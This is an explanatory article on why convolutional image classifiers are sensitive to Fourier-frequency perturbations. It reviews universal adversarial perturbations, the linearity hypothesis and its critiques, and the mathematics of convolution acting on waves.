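# Why convolutional networks are sensitive to particular Fourier frequencies

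## What does it mean for an image classifier to be sensitive to a frequency?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that processes an image through a stack of layers, most of which apply the same small filters at every position. After training on labelled photographs, such a network can usually name what a new photograph shows. But adding the same faint wave pattern (evenly spaced stripes across the whole picture) to thousands of photographs can change the network's answer on many of them, even though the pictures look much the same to a person. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested one such wave on four networks. At a strength of 10 brightness levels out of 255, it changed around 40% of the predictions.

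A wave's frequency is the spacing and direction of its stripes. A classifier is sensitive to a frequency when adding a wave of that frequency to images, at some fixed small strength, changes a large share of its predictions. Tsuzuku and Sato's explanation starts from the idea that networks behave almost linearly, so most of the background it requires is linear algebra.

### Images and perturbations as vectors

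A colour photograph is a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. Networks for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image can be written as a column vector $x$ with $n = 224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ entries. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories, $n$ is only 3,072. Some papers use pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so the scale should be checked before comparing numbers between papers.

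A perturbation is a second vector $\delta$ of the same length, which one adds to the image. Its size depends on the choice of norm:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_k |\delta_k|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k \delta_k^2}.$$

The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all values. A change that is small in one norm can be large in the other. For example, turning one pixel from black to white has a maximum norm of 1 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.7, while shifting every value of a 224 by 224 image by 10/255 has a maximum norm of 0.04 and a Euclidean norm of about 15.

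An adversarial perturbation is a small change that someone chooses to make a model give a wrong answer, usually for one particular image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as the shortest vector $r(x)$, in the Euclidean norm, for which the predicted label of $x + r(x)$ differs from that of $x$. A new image needs a new calculation. A universal perturbation is a single vector $v$ that works on most images at once. In the formal version from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, $v$ has to satisfy two conditions, where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier predicts for $x$:

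$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Pr\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

Here $\xi$ is the maximum size of the perturbation, and $\rho$ is the share of images it is meant to affect. The fool ratio is the percentage of images whose label actually changes.

The fool ratio does not depend on whether the network's original prediction was correct. This distinguishes it from test error, which *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses. The ordinary ImageNet network in that paper classifies about 76% of clean images correctly, so its test error is about 24% without any perturbation, while its fool ratio would be zero.

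The two papers also differ in the sign of the wave. Tsuzuku and Sato add the same wave to every image, while Yin and colleagues randomly add or subtract it. This would matter a lot for a linear classifier with two equally common classes, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out in their 2017 analysis. Adding one fixed vector pushes every image the same way, so at most half of them can cross the boundary. If one can choose whether to add or subtract the vector for each image, a single direction is enough to push them all across.

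### What a convolution does

A convolutional layer has a kernel, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The layer places the kernel over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, and adds up the products to get one output value. It then repeats this at the next position with the same weights.

This is a linear operation, so one can write it as a matrix acting on the flattened image. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, work through a 3 by 3 kernel on a 4 by 4 image. The kernel fits in four positions, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns, and every row contains the same nine weights, shifted along, with zeros elsewhere. (Signal processing distinguishes convolution from cross-correlation, which differ by a flip of the kernel. Dumoulin and Visin note that the two are interchangeable when training sets the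 weights.)

Real layers have several channels. The input might have three, one per colour, and the output 64, each the result of a different set of kernels. In the notation of Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, the value of output channel $c$ at row $a$ and column $b$ is

$$Y_{c,a,b} = \sum_{d}\sum_{p,q} K_{p,q,c,d}\, X_{d,a+p,b+q},$$

where $d$ runs over the input channels and $p, q$ over the positions in the kernel. Sharing weights saves an enormous number of parameters. A layer with 3 by 3 kernels from 3 channels to 64 has 1,728 weights, and an unrestricted matrix between the same spaces, for a 224 by 224 image, would have roughly 480 billion entries. The saving also restricts which linear maps the layer can express.

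Stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. A stride of 2 gives the same result as a stride of 1 followed by throwing away every second output in each direction, which makes it a form of subsampling. Padding is what the layer puts around the edges so that the kernel has something to cover there. With input width $N$, kernel width $k$, padding $p$ on each side and stride $s$, the output width is

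$$\left\lfloor \frac{N + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1,$$

so a 3 by 3 kernel with padding 1 keeps a width of 224 at stride 1 and cuts it to 112 at stride 2.

In practice, convolutional layers usually pad their input with zeros. Theoretical work commonly assumes circular padding instead. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes how, with circular padding, a kernel that reaches past one edge takes its pixels from the opposite side. This makes every position in the image equivalent, which is why the assumption is standard. Real photographs don't wrap around this way, and Sedghi and colleagues treat circular padding as an approximation to what practical layers do.

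A whole network isn't linear. Between convolutions it applies an activation function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and it may include max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

### Waves and the Fourier transform

A Fourier basis function is a wave of one frequency and orientation that fills the whole image. On an $N$ by $N$ grid, with rows $a$ and columns $b$ counted from zero, a real wave of frequency $(i, j)$ is

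$$w_{a,b} = \varepsilon \cos\left(\frac{2\pi (ia + jb)}{N} + \varphi\right).$$

The pattern goes through $i$ cycles from top to bottom and $j$ cycles from left to right. The amplitude $\varepsilon$ sets its strength, and the phase $\varphi$ sets where the stripes begin. Frequency $(0,0)$ is a uniform change in brightness, $(0,1)$ is one cycle of light and dark across the width, and $(N/2, N/2)$ is a checkerboard of single pixels.

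Any image is a sum of such waves, and the discrete Fourier transform finds how much of each it contains:

$$S(x)_{i,j} = \sum_{a=0}^{N-1}\sum_{b=0}^{N-1} x_{a,b}\, \exp\left(\frac{-2\pi\sqrt{-1}\,(ia+jb)}{N}\right).$$

Each $S(x)_{i,j}$ is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives its phase. An inverse formula rebuilds the image exactly from these numbers.

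Complex exponentials simplify the algebra, but pixel values are real. A cosine is the average of two exponentials that turn in opposite directions, $\exp(\sqrt{-1}\,\theta)$ and $\exp(-\sqrt{-1}\,\theta)$, so a real wave needs frequency $(-i,-j)$ as well as $(i,j)$. On a grid of whole pixels, $-i$ and $N-i are the same frequency, because the extra $N$ cycles add one full turn per pixel, which doesn't change the sampled values. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that an image is real exactly when its coefficients at $(i,j)$ and $(N-i,N-j)$ are complex conjugates (equal in magnitude and opposite in angle). Their test perturbation, the single Fourier attack, therefore always uses both frequencies.

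The same fact explains why the highest frequency is $N/2$. On a width of eight pixels, for example, a cosine with five cycles takes the same values as one with three. The same fact also makes nearly half of the $N^2$ frequencies redundant for real-valued images. A 32 by 32 grid has 1,024 frequencies, but only 514 are distinct, because 1,020 of them form 510 pairs and the other four (such as the checkerboard) are their own partners.

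### Stretching: singular values and vectors

For a linear map, sensitivity has an exact meaning. Some input directions come out longer than others, and the most sensitive direction is the one that the map stretches most. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,1)$ becomes $(3,3)$, which is three times as long, while $(1,-1)$ is unchanged. Inputs in other directions are stretched by a factor between 1 and 3. For example, $(1,0)$ becomes $(2,1)$, which is about 2.24 times as long. The factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of $A$, and the directions $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, scaled to length one, are its right singular vectors. A larger matrix has more right singular vectors, all at right angles to one another, and in general the map changes their directions as well as their lengths. The largest singular value is the largest factor by which any input's length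 can grow. Sedghi and colleagues care about singular values because they bound how much a layer can amplify or shrink a signal.

This matrix is also a convolution on a two-pixel image with circular padding. Each output is twice the corresponding pixel plus its neighbour. The right singular vectors are the flat image and the alternating image, which are the only two waves possible on two pixels. Changing the off-diagonal 1s to −1 leaves these vectors unchanged but swaps their factors, so the matrix becomes more sensitive to the alternating wave than to the flat one.

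### How large the perturbations are

A common limit for universal perturbations on ImageNet is 10/255 in the maximum norm. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues limited perturbations to 10 in the maximum norm, on the 0 to 255 scale, or 2,000 in the Euclidean norm. The average image in their data had norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so both limits were about 4% of the average image's norm. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021) also used 10/255. Tsuzuku and Sato mapped sensitivity frequency by frequency, using 10/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 20/255 for ImageNet, and 30/255 for three simpler datasets of digits and clothing. They clipped the perturbed images to the valid pixel range, so the change shrinks wherever an image is already nearly black or white.

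Perturbations with the same maximum norm can have quite different Euclidean norms. The average of a squared cosine over whole cycles is one half, so a wave of amplitude $\varepsilon$ over $n$ pixel values has Euclidean norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$. Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has an average square of $\varepsilon^2/3$, so its norm is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$. Tsuzuku and Sato also tried the sign of a wave, which sets every value to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ and so has norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. This is no longer a pure wave, since hard-edged stripes generally contain higher frequencies too. The wave formula doesn't apply to the four frequencies that are their own partners. For example, a checkerboard at full strength has norm $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$.

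| Perturbation at 10/255 | Euclidean norm | CIFAR-10 image | 224 by 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ | 1.3 | 8.8 |
| Wave | $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$ | 1.5 | 10.8 |
| Sign of a wave | $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ | 2.2 | 15.2 |

So when a wave and uniform noise have the same maximum norm, the wave's Euclidean norm is about 22% larger. The wave in the last column would also exceed the 2016 Euclidean limit of about 7.8 on the 0 to 1 scale.

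Yin and colleagues fix the Euclidean norm instead, at 4 for CIFAR-10 and at 15.7 or 24 for ImageNet. They perturb each colour channel independently and don't say whether the norm applies to each channel or to all three together. A norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 means an amplitude of about 26/255 if it covers all three channels, and about 45/255 if it applies to each one. Either way, their waves are considerably stronger than Tsuzuku and Sato's on the same images.

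### Two ways to draw a heat map

Both groups present their results as Fourier heat maps, pictures with one point per frequency, coloured by how much a wave of that frequency harms the model. Tsuzuku and Sato let $i$ and $j$ run from 0 to $N-1$, which puts the lowest frequencies in the corners and the highest, around $(N/2,N/2)$, at the centre. Yin and colleagues put the low frequencies at the centre instead. A bright spot in the middle therefore means sensitivity to pixel-scale checkerboards in Tsuzuku and Sato's maps, and to smooth shading in Yin and colleagues' maps. Swapping each quarter of the picture with the one diagonally opposite converts one layout to the other.

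Recent papers tend to put low frequencies at the centre of their plots. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) does this for image spectra, and Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) do it for CIFAR-10 heat maps in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. Ueno and colleagues call a frequency low when $|i|+|j| \le 8$, counting from the centre, but there is no agreed cut-off. The ImageNet maps of Yin and colleagues show only the central 63 by 63 square, so their outer edge is at 31 cycles in each direction, well short of the maximum of 112.

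## Does near-linear behaviour explain why small perturbations fool neural networks?

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that small perturbations fool neural networks because the networks are too linear. Tsuzuku and Sato build on this idea, called the linear explanation or linearity hypothesis. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered in 2013 that tiny perturbations can fool deep networks, had suspected nearly the opposite, that extreme nonlinearity was to blame. They pictured wrong answers as small pockets spread densely through the space of images, like the rational numbers among the reals, so that a random test image would almost never land in a pocket but would always have one very close by.

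### How small changes add up

Take a linear model that scores an image with a dot product $w^\top x$, using one weight per pixel value. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ gives

$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta,$$

so the score moves by $w^\top \eta$, whatever the image is. Now limit every entry of $\eta$ to a size of at most $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues motivate this limit with the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't react to changes smaller than that.

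Each pixel value contributes $w_k \eta_k$ to the shift, and the contributions don't interact. To make the shift as large as possible, one sets $\eta_k$ to $+\epsilon$ where the weight is positive and to $-\epsilon$ where it is negative, which is to say $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Every term then equals $\epsilon |w_k|$, and the total is

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_k |w_k| = \epsilon m n,$$

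where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixel values. The maximum norm of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however large the image is, while the shift grows in proportion to $n$.

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3{,}072$. If the average weight has size 0.01 and $\epsilon = 10/255$, the score moves by about 1.2, even though the average pixel value contributes only 0.0004. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon \|w\|_2$, which is about 0.02 if all the weights have the same size. The aligned perturbation therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as a random one with the same maximum and Euclidean norms. This factor is $\sqrt{n}$, so it is 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image. This would explain why a classifier can tolerate noise of a given strength and still fail on a chosen pattern of the same strength.

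Whether a given shift changes the answer depends on how far the score was from the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie. For a two-class classifier that outputs the sign of $w^\top x + b$, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has size

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_1} \;\text{ in the maximum norm,} \qquad \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2} \;\text{ in the Euclidean norm,}$$

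where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. This is a margin divided by a measure of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents this linear calculation as the cleanest explanation of adversarial examples. The formula also shows that a linear classifier can be perfectly robust, provided that its margins are large compared with its weights.

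### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single weight vector. But near a given image one can replace its loss $J$ (the quantity that training minimises) with a linear approximation:

$$J(x + \eta) \approx J(x) + \eta^\top \nabla_x J(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J(x)$ lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. It takes the place of $w$, and the argument about signs then goes through unchanged:

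$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x)\right).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and it requires one backward pass through the network. For logistic regression, a linear two-class model that outputs a probability, the method finds the exact perturbation that does the most damage without changing any pixel by more than $\epsilon$. This perturbation reduces the margin of every image by exactly $\epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the model's weight vector.

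Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on linear models and on maxout networks, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | $\epsilon$ | Error on perturbed images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s against 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
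| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, preprocessed | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Before the perturbation, the logistic regression had an error rate of 1.6% on the same digits. These perturbations aren't all small by the standards of later work. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 brightness levels out of 255, which the paper justifies by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to preprocessed images with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it doesn't convert directly into brightness levels.

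Two comparisons in the paper give more direct evidence about the cause. The first is with a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a stored centre and so is far from linear. The attack still gave it an error rate of 55.4% on MNIST, but its average confidence on the mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. The second is between training with gradient-sign examples and training with random noise. A maxout network whose training included gradient-sign examples misclassified 17.9% of new ones. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The dot-product argument predicts this difference, because random noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed weight vector.

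The attack's success is fairly weak evidence that networks are nearly linear. The gradient points uphill for any smooth function, so a successful step shows that the loss was higher at the end, but not that it rose linearly along the way. Goodfellow and colleagues tracked how the class scores changed along the way for one MNIST digit in a maxout network. As they increased $\epsilon$, each score followed a visibly piecewise linear path, and the wrong answers stayed stable over a wide range.

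### Transfer between images and between models

The linear explanation makes it much less surprising that a perturbation made for one image or network can work on another, which would be hard to explain if wrong answers lay in tiny, isolated regions of input space. A perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient, so many directions work. In an exactly linear model, the gradient is also the same for every image.

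Local linearity alone does not explain why the same perturbation works on different images. A network could be exactly linear near each photograph and still have an unrelated gradient at each one. It would then be vulnerable to perturbations tailored to single images, but a fixed wave would do no better than noise. A universal perturbation can exist only if the network is sensitive to the same directions across different images.

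To explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier learned from that data. They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and running two shallow models on them. The linear softmax classifier predicted the same class as the maxout network 54.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 16.0% of the time. Much of the gap comes from the models' different error rates. When the maxout network and the shallow model were both wrong, they agreed 84.6% of the time for the softmax classifier and 54.3% for the radial basis function network.

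The comparison favours the linear account, but 54.3% agreement is high for a model chosen as the nonlinear contrast. With nine wrong digits to choose from, uniform guessing would give about 11%. The paper attributes the high figure to a strong linear component in the radial basis function network. Another explanation may be that a distorted 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, so quite different models would make the same mistakes whether or not they behaved linearly. The paper claims only that linear behaviour is a major cause of the shared mistakes, not the sole cause.

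### Is high dimension enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the dimension argument accounts for the growth of only one of the two terms in the sum. The shift $w^\top \eta$ grows with $n$, but so does the clean score $w^\top x$, as long as the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so their ratio stays constant.

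They checked this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies the dimension by 51, and fitting a linear support vector machine (a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. The perturbation needed to misclassify 99% of the test digits had a Euclidean norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. That is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions gave the attacker no advantage.

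The best reply is that enlarging a digit adds pixels but no new content, so the weights align with the image exactly as well as before. The effect of a shift then depends on how good that alignment is. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose that every pixel value is 0.5 above or below mid-grey, and measure the score relative to a plain grey image. If the signs of the weights match the image perfectly, the clean score is about 15, and a shift of 1.2 makes little difference. If they match no better than chance, the clean score is typically about 0.3, and the same shift is about four times as large. The ratio of shift to score is independent of $n$ with perfect alignment and grows like $\sqrt{n}$ with chance alignment. A trained classifier should fall somewhere in between.

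Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To move an image to the classifier's boundary, one has to turn the right half grey, and a person would also place that grey image between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linearity and high dimension are sufficient by themselves to produce adversarial examples, and this problem rules that out. It does not contradict their more careful statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

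Tanay and Griffin argue that a classifier's vulnerability to small perturbations depends on the tilt of its boundary. They compare its weight vector with that of the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer average. The angle between the two vectors measures how strong the adversarial examples are. This angle can be large without any loss of accuracy if the boundary tilts along a direction in which the data barely vary. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 along one axis and a millionth along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance axis changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the typical image more than six times closer to the boundary. Training on clean images therefore does almost nothing to favour the less tilted, safer boundary. In their experiments with support vector machines,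 strong regularisation (a penalty on large weights) kept the angle small and weak regularisation let it grow.

Boundary tilting doesn't require curvature, since the tilted boundary is flat. It is therefore better seen as an amendment to the linear explanation than as an alternative to it. Near-linearity lets small changes to the input add up, and the weight vector determines how strongly they affect the classification.

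### How straight are real networks?

ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative values with zero, divide the space of images into a huge number of regions, within each of which the network is exactly linear apart from an added constant. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, wrote an algorithm that cuts the straight line between any two images into its exact linear pieces. They took the linear explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same piece, but they found many pieces between the two. Lines in the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces per unit of length than lines in random directions. In one of their two datasets, the median ratio of gradient-sign to random crossings per unit of length was 1.36 for ordinarily trained networks, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.99 and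 1.76.

A function with many linear pieces can still be nearly linear if its gradient changes only slightly from one piece to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur accept this, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients in the pieces along the way to the adversarial one. The average error was more than 250%, which is much harder to reconcile with a nearly constant gradient than a large number of pieces is.

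The measurement compares whole gradients, but the effect of a step along $\eta$ depends only on the gradient's component in that direction. In thousands of dimensions, a gradient can change enormously in directions perpendicular to $\eta$ while its component along $\eta$ changes fairly little. The score would then still change steadily on the way to the boundary. So the measurement counts heavily against the idea that one gradient describes the whole neighbourhood, but less heavily against the idea that a step along $\eta$ has roughly the predicted effect.

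Mathematicians have made the "many regions, similar gradients" idea precise for networks with random weights. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from a general inequality. For a network with a single output $f$, the error of the linear approximation after a step $u$ is at most $\|u\|$ times the largest change in the gradient within that distance. If the approximation were exact, a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$ would bring the output to zero. It is therefore enough that

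$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x+v)\| \ll \|\nabla f(x)\| \quad \text{whenever} \quad \|v\| \lesssim \frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The condition allows these jumps if their total is small, as it is in wide random networks.

The theorems reached this generality in stages:

- Daniely and Schacham proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) that following the gradient for a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension, flips the sign of the output. Their proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before.
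- Bubeck and colleagues showed in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) that one step of that length is enough for two-layer networks, without the narrowing.
- Bartlett and colleagues extended the single-step result to any fixed depth, for layers whose widths are polynomially related.

Ignoring constants, $1/\sqrt{d}$ of an image's length is 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 by 224 colour image. The constants aren't negligible, since the one in Bartlett and colleagues' bound grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that if depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples.

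These proofs support the linear explanation's mechanism, including its dependence on dimension, because a random weight vector aligns with the image only by chance. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022), which extends the results to other activation functions, adds that high-dimensional geometry alone can explain why adversarial examples are everywhere but not why a simple gradient step finds them. Near-linearity explains both. But networks have random weights only before training, and Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers fully connected networks, not convolutional ones. The proofs leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur's 250% figure suggests that at least some trained networks don't satisfy the condition above, although that condition is sufficient rather than necessary.

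In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested two trained ResNets, which are deep convolutional networks with shortcut connections, on 100 CIFAR-10 test images that both classified correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also sampled random directions within the space these directions spanned. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added directions, so the boundary stays close to an image across a large continuous space. This fits Goodfellow and colleagues' account of broad subspaces and is hard to reconcile with isolated pockets.

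However, at every point that Paiton and colleagues examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others, and it curved more within the adversarial directions than within random ones. So trained networks seem to be closest to linear in the directions least useful to an attacker.

Both this study and Sotoudeh and Thakur's also found that adversarial training (training on perturbed images) makes networks *more* linear. Paiton and colleagues measured flatter boundaries, and Sotoudeh and Thakur counted up to five times fewer linear pieces. If vulnerability came from being "too linear", one would expect the reverse. The distance formula from the linear model explains most of this, because robustness depends on the margin relative to the gradient, and a very linear function can also have a very small gradient. An attack's success rate is therefore not a reliable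 measure of linearity. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) uses it as one, treating a larger drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as a sign of a more linear network. By that measure, adversarially trained networks would count as less linear, although the direct measurements found them to be more linear.

### Curved boundaries and universal perturbations

For universal perturbations there is a more specific objection. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared what flat and curved boundaries predict. Take each image's shortest adversarial perturbation $r(x)$, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the boundary is locally flat and that these vectors all lie in a subspace of dimension $m$. Then some vector $v$ of length at most

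$$\rho = \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta}$$

(where $e \approx 2.718$) changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images, if one may choose whether to add or subtract it. Random noise would need a length on the order of $\sqrt{d}$. For a linear classifier with $L$ classes, $m$ is at most $L-1$, so the noise can need to be much longer than the perturbation. The theorem shows that flat boundaries produce universal perturbations when their orientations agree across images.

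In deep networks, the vectors $r(x)$ cluster in a subspace with more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too loose to explain how small real universal perturbations are. A second theorem uses the curvature of the decision boundary instead. If the boundary bends towards the image along the same directions for most images, a small perturbation along those directions moves most images across it. The perturbation needed gets smaller as the curvature increases.

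Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. They estimated the shared curved directions from 100 training images, then drew random vectors from the space they span, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The group's original search algorithm from 2016 achieved a comparable rate but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors drawn from the subspace of the $r(x)$ did markedly worse.

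This is good evidence that curvature matters for universal perturbations, which the linear explanation doesn't account for. The linear part is still relevant, though, because the same study found that the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. A linear model can also have a high fool ratio. The limit of one half for a fixed perturbation applies to two equally common classes. With ten equally common classes, one vector that pushes every image towards the same class could change up to 90% of a linear classifier's predictions.

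Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks bend *away* from the image on average. This seems to conflict with the inward curvature that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found, but the two groups looked at different directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues picked out the directions with the most inward curvature averaged over many images. Paiton and colleagues followed the nearest boundary points of one image at a time, and at the very nearest point the boundary can bend inwards only so sharply before another part of it would be closer to the image.

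Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, examined what happens along such shared directions. They found them by a similar method in several convolutional networks, moved images along one direction at a time and tracked the score of a class. In one example, adding faint diamond-shaped striping to a picture of a deer made a CIFAR-10 network answer "frog", and it did much the same to other pictures. Writing $i^{d}$ for an image's component along the direction and $i^{\perp}$ for the rest of the image, they found that the class score is roughly a sum of two separate parts:

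$$F_c(i) \approx G(i^{d}) + H(i^{\perp}).$$

A linear model has this form, with $G$ a straight line. In the networks, $G$ was often roughly symmetric, so adding and subtracting the pattern both raised the score of "frog", which cannot happen in a linear function. The symmetry comes partly from how Jetley and colleagues chose the directions, since a search for strong curvature tends to find responses that bend the same way on both sides. But because $G$ is separate from the rest of the score, the pattern's effect barely depends on the image underneath, as a universal perturbation requires. Networks can therefore share this property of a linear model without being linear. Jetley and colleagues also found that the networks' accuracy depends on the same directions, so suppressing the response to them makes ordinary classification worse.

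### What the Fourier argument needs

Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no consensus on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples. Their candidate is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In small artificial models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness through adversarial training changed superposition. For the image classifier ResNet18, they report only the second effect.

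Tsuzuku and Sato's argument can hold whether or not the linear explanation is correct. They present it as an extension of that explanation, which they summarise as three assumptions: networks behave like linear classifiers, adversarial perturbations line up with the weights, and different models learn similar functions. But they concede that the linear approximation may not hold well for deep networks. Even then, they expect some waves to strongly disturb a network's hidden representations, the values that its intermediate layers compute.

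This is a much weaker claim. It doesn't require the gradient to stay constant all the way to the decision boundary, and it allows the boundary to curve. Each convolution is a linear map by construction, so if $M$ is the first convolution and $w$ a wave, then $M(x+w) = Mx + Mw$. The wave therefore adds the same disturbance $Mw$ to the layer's output for every image. The next step is uncertain, because the signal then passes through activation functions whose response depends on the image. For the argument to hold, enough of the disturbance must survive, on enough images, to change the final answer. If the activation functions scattered it differently for each image, a well-chosen wave would be no more harmful than random noise of the same size.

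## Why are waves the most sensitive directions of a convolutional layer?

With stride 1 and circular padding, a convolutional layer stretches some wave at least as much as any other pattern, whatever its weights are, because it applies the same weights at every position.

### Shifting a wave only multiplies it by a constant

Take a single row of $N$ pixels whose two ends join, and let $\omega = \exp(2\pi\sqrt{-1}/N)$. The complex wave of frequency $j$ has the value $w_a = \omega^{ja}$ at pixel $a$. Write $S$ for the operation that moves every value one pixel to the left. Then

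$$(Sw)_a = w_{a+1} = \omega^{j(a+1)} = \omega^{j}\, w_a,$$

so the shifted wave is just the original wave times $\omega^j$. This also holds where the row wraps around, because the wave completes a whole number of cycles. Most patterns don't behave like this. Shifting a single bright pixel lights up a different pixel, for example, and no multiplication can do that.

A convolution with weights $k_p$ is a weighted sum of shifts. Its output at pixel $a$ is $\sum_p k_p x_{a+p}$, so for a wave

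$$Cw = \sum_p k_p S^p w = \Big(\sum_p k_p\, \omega^{jp}\Big) w = \hat{k}_j\, w.$$

Convolution multiplies the wave by a single number $\hat{k}_j$, the filter's frequency response at $j$. Its magnitude $|\hat{k}_j|$ is the gain.

Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, reaches the waves from the other direction. He starts from the fact that a convolution and a shift commute, meaning that their order doesn't affect the result. If $w$ is a wave, then

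$$S(Cw) = C(Sw) = \omega^j (Cw),$$

so a shift multiplies $Cw$ by $\omega^j$ too. Up to a constant factor, $w$ is the only vector with this property, because each frequency has a different $\omega^j$. So $Cw$ has to be a multiple of $w$. This version of the argument never mentions the kernel's size, and it applies to any linear map that commutes with shifts.

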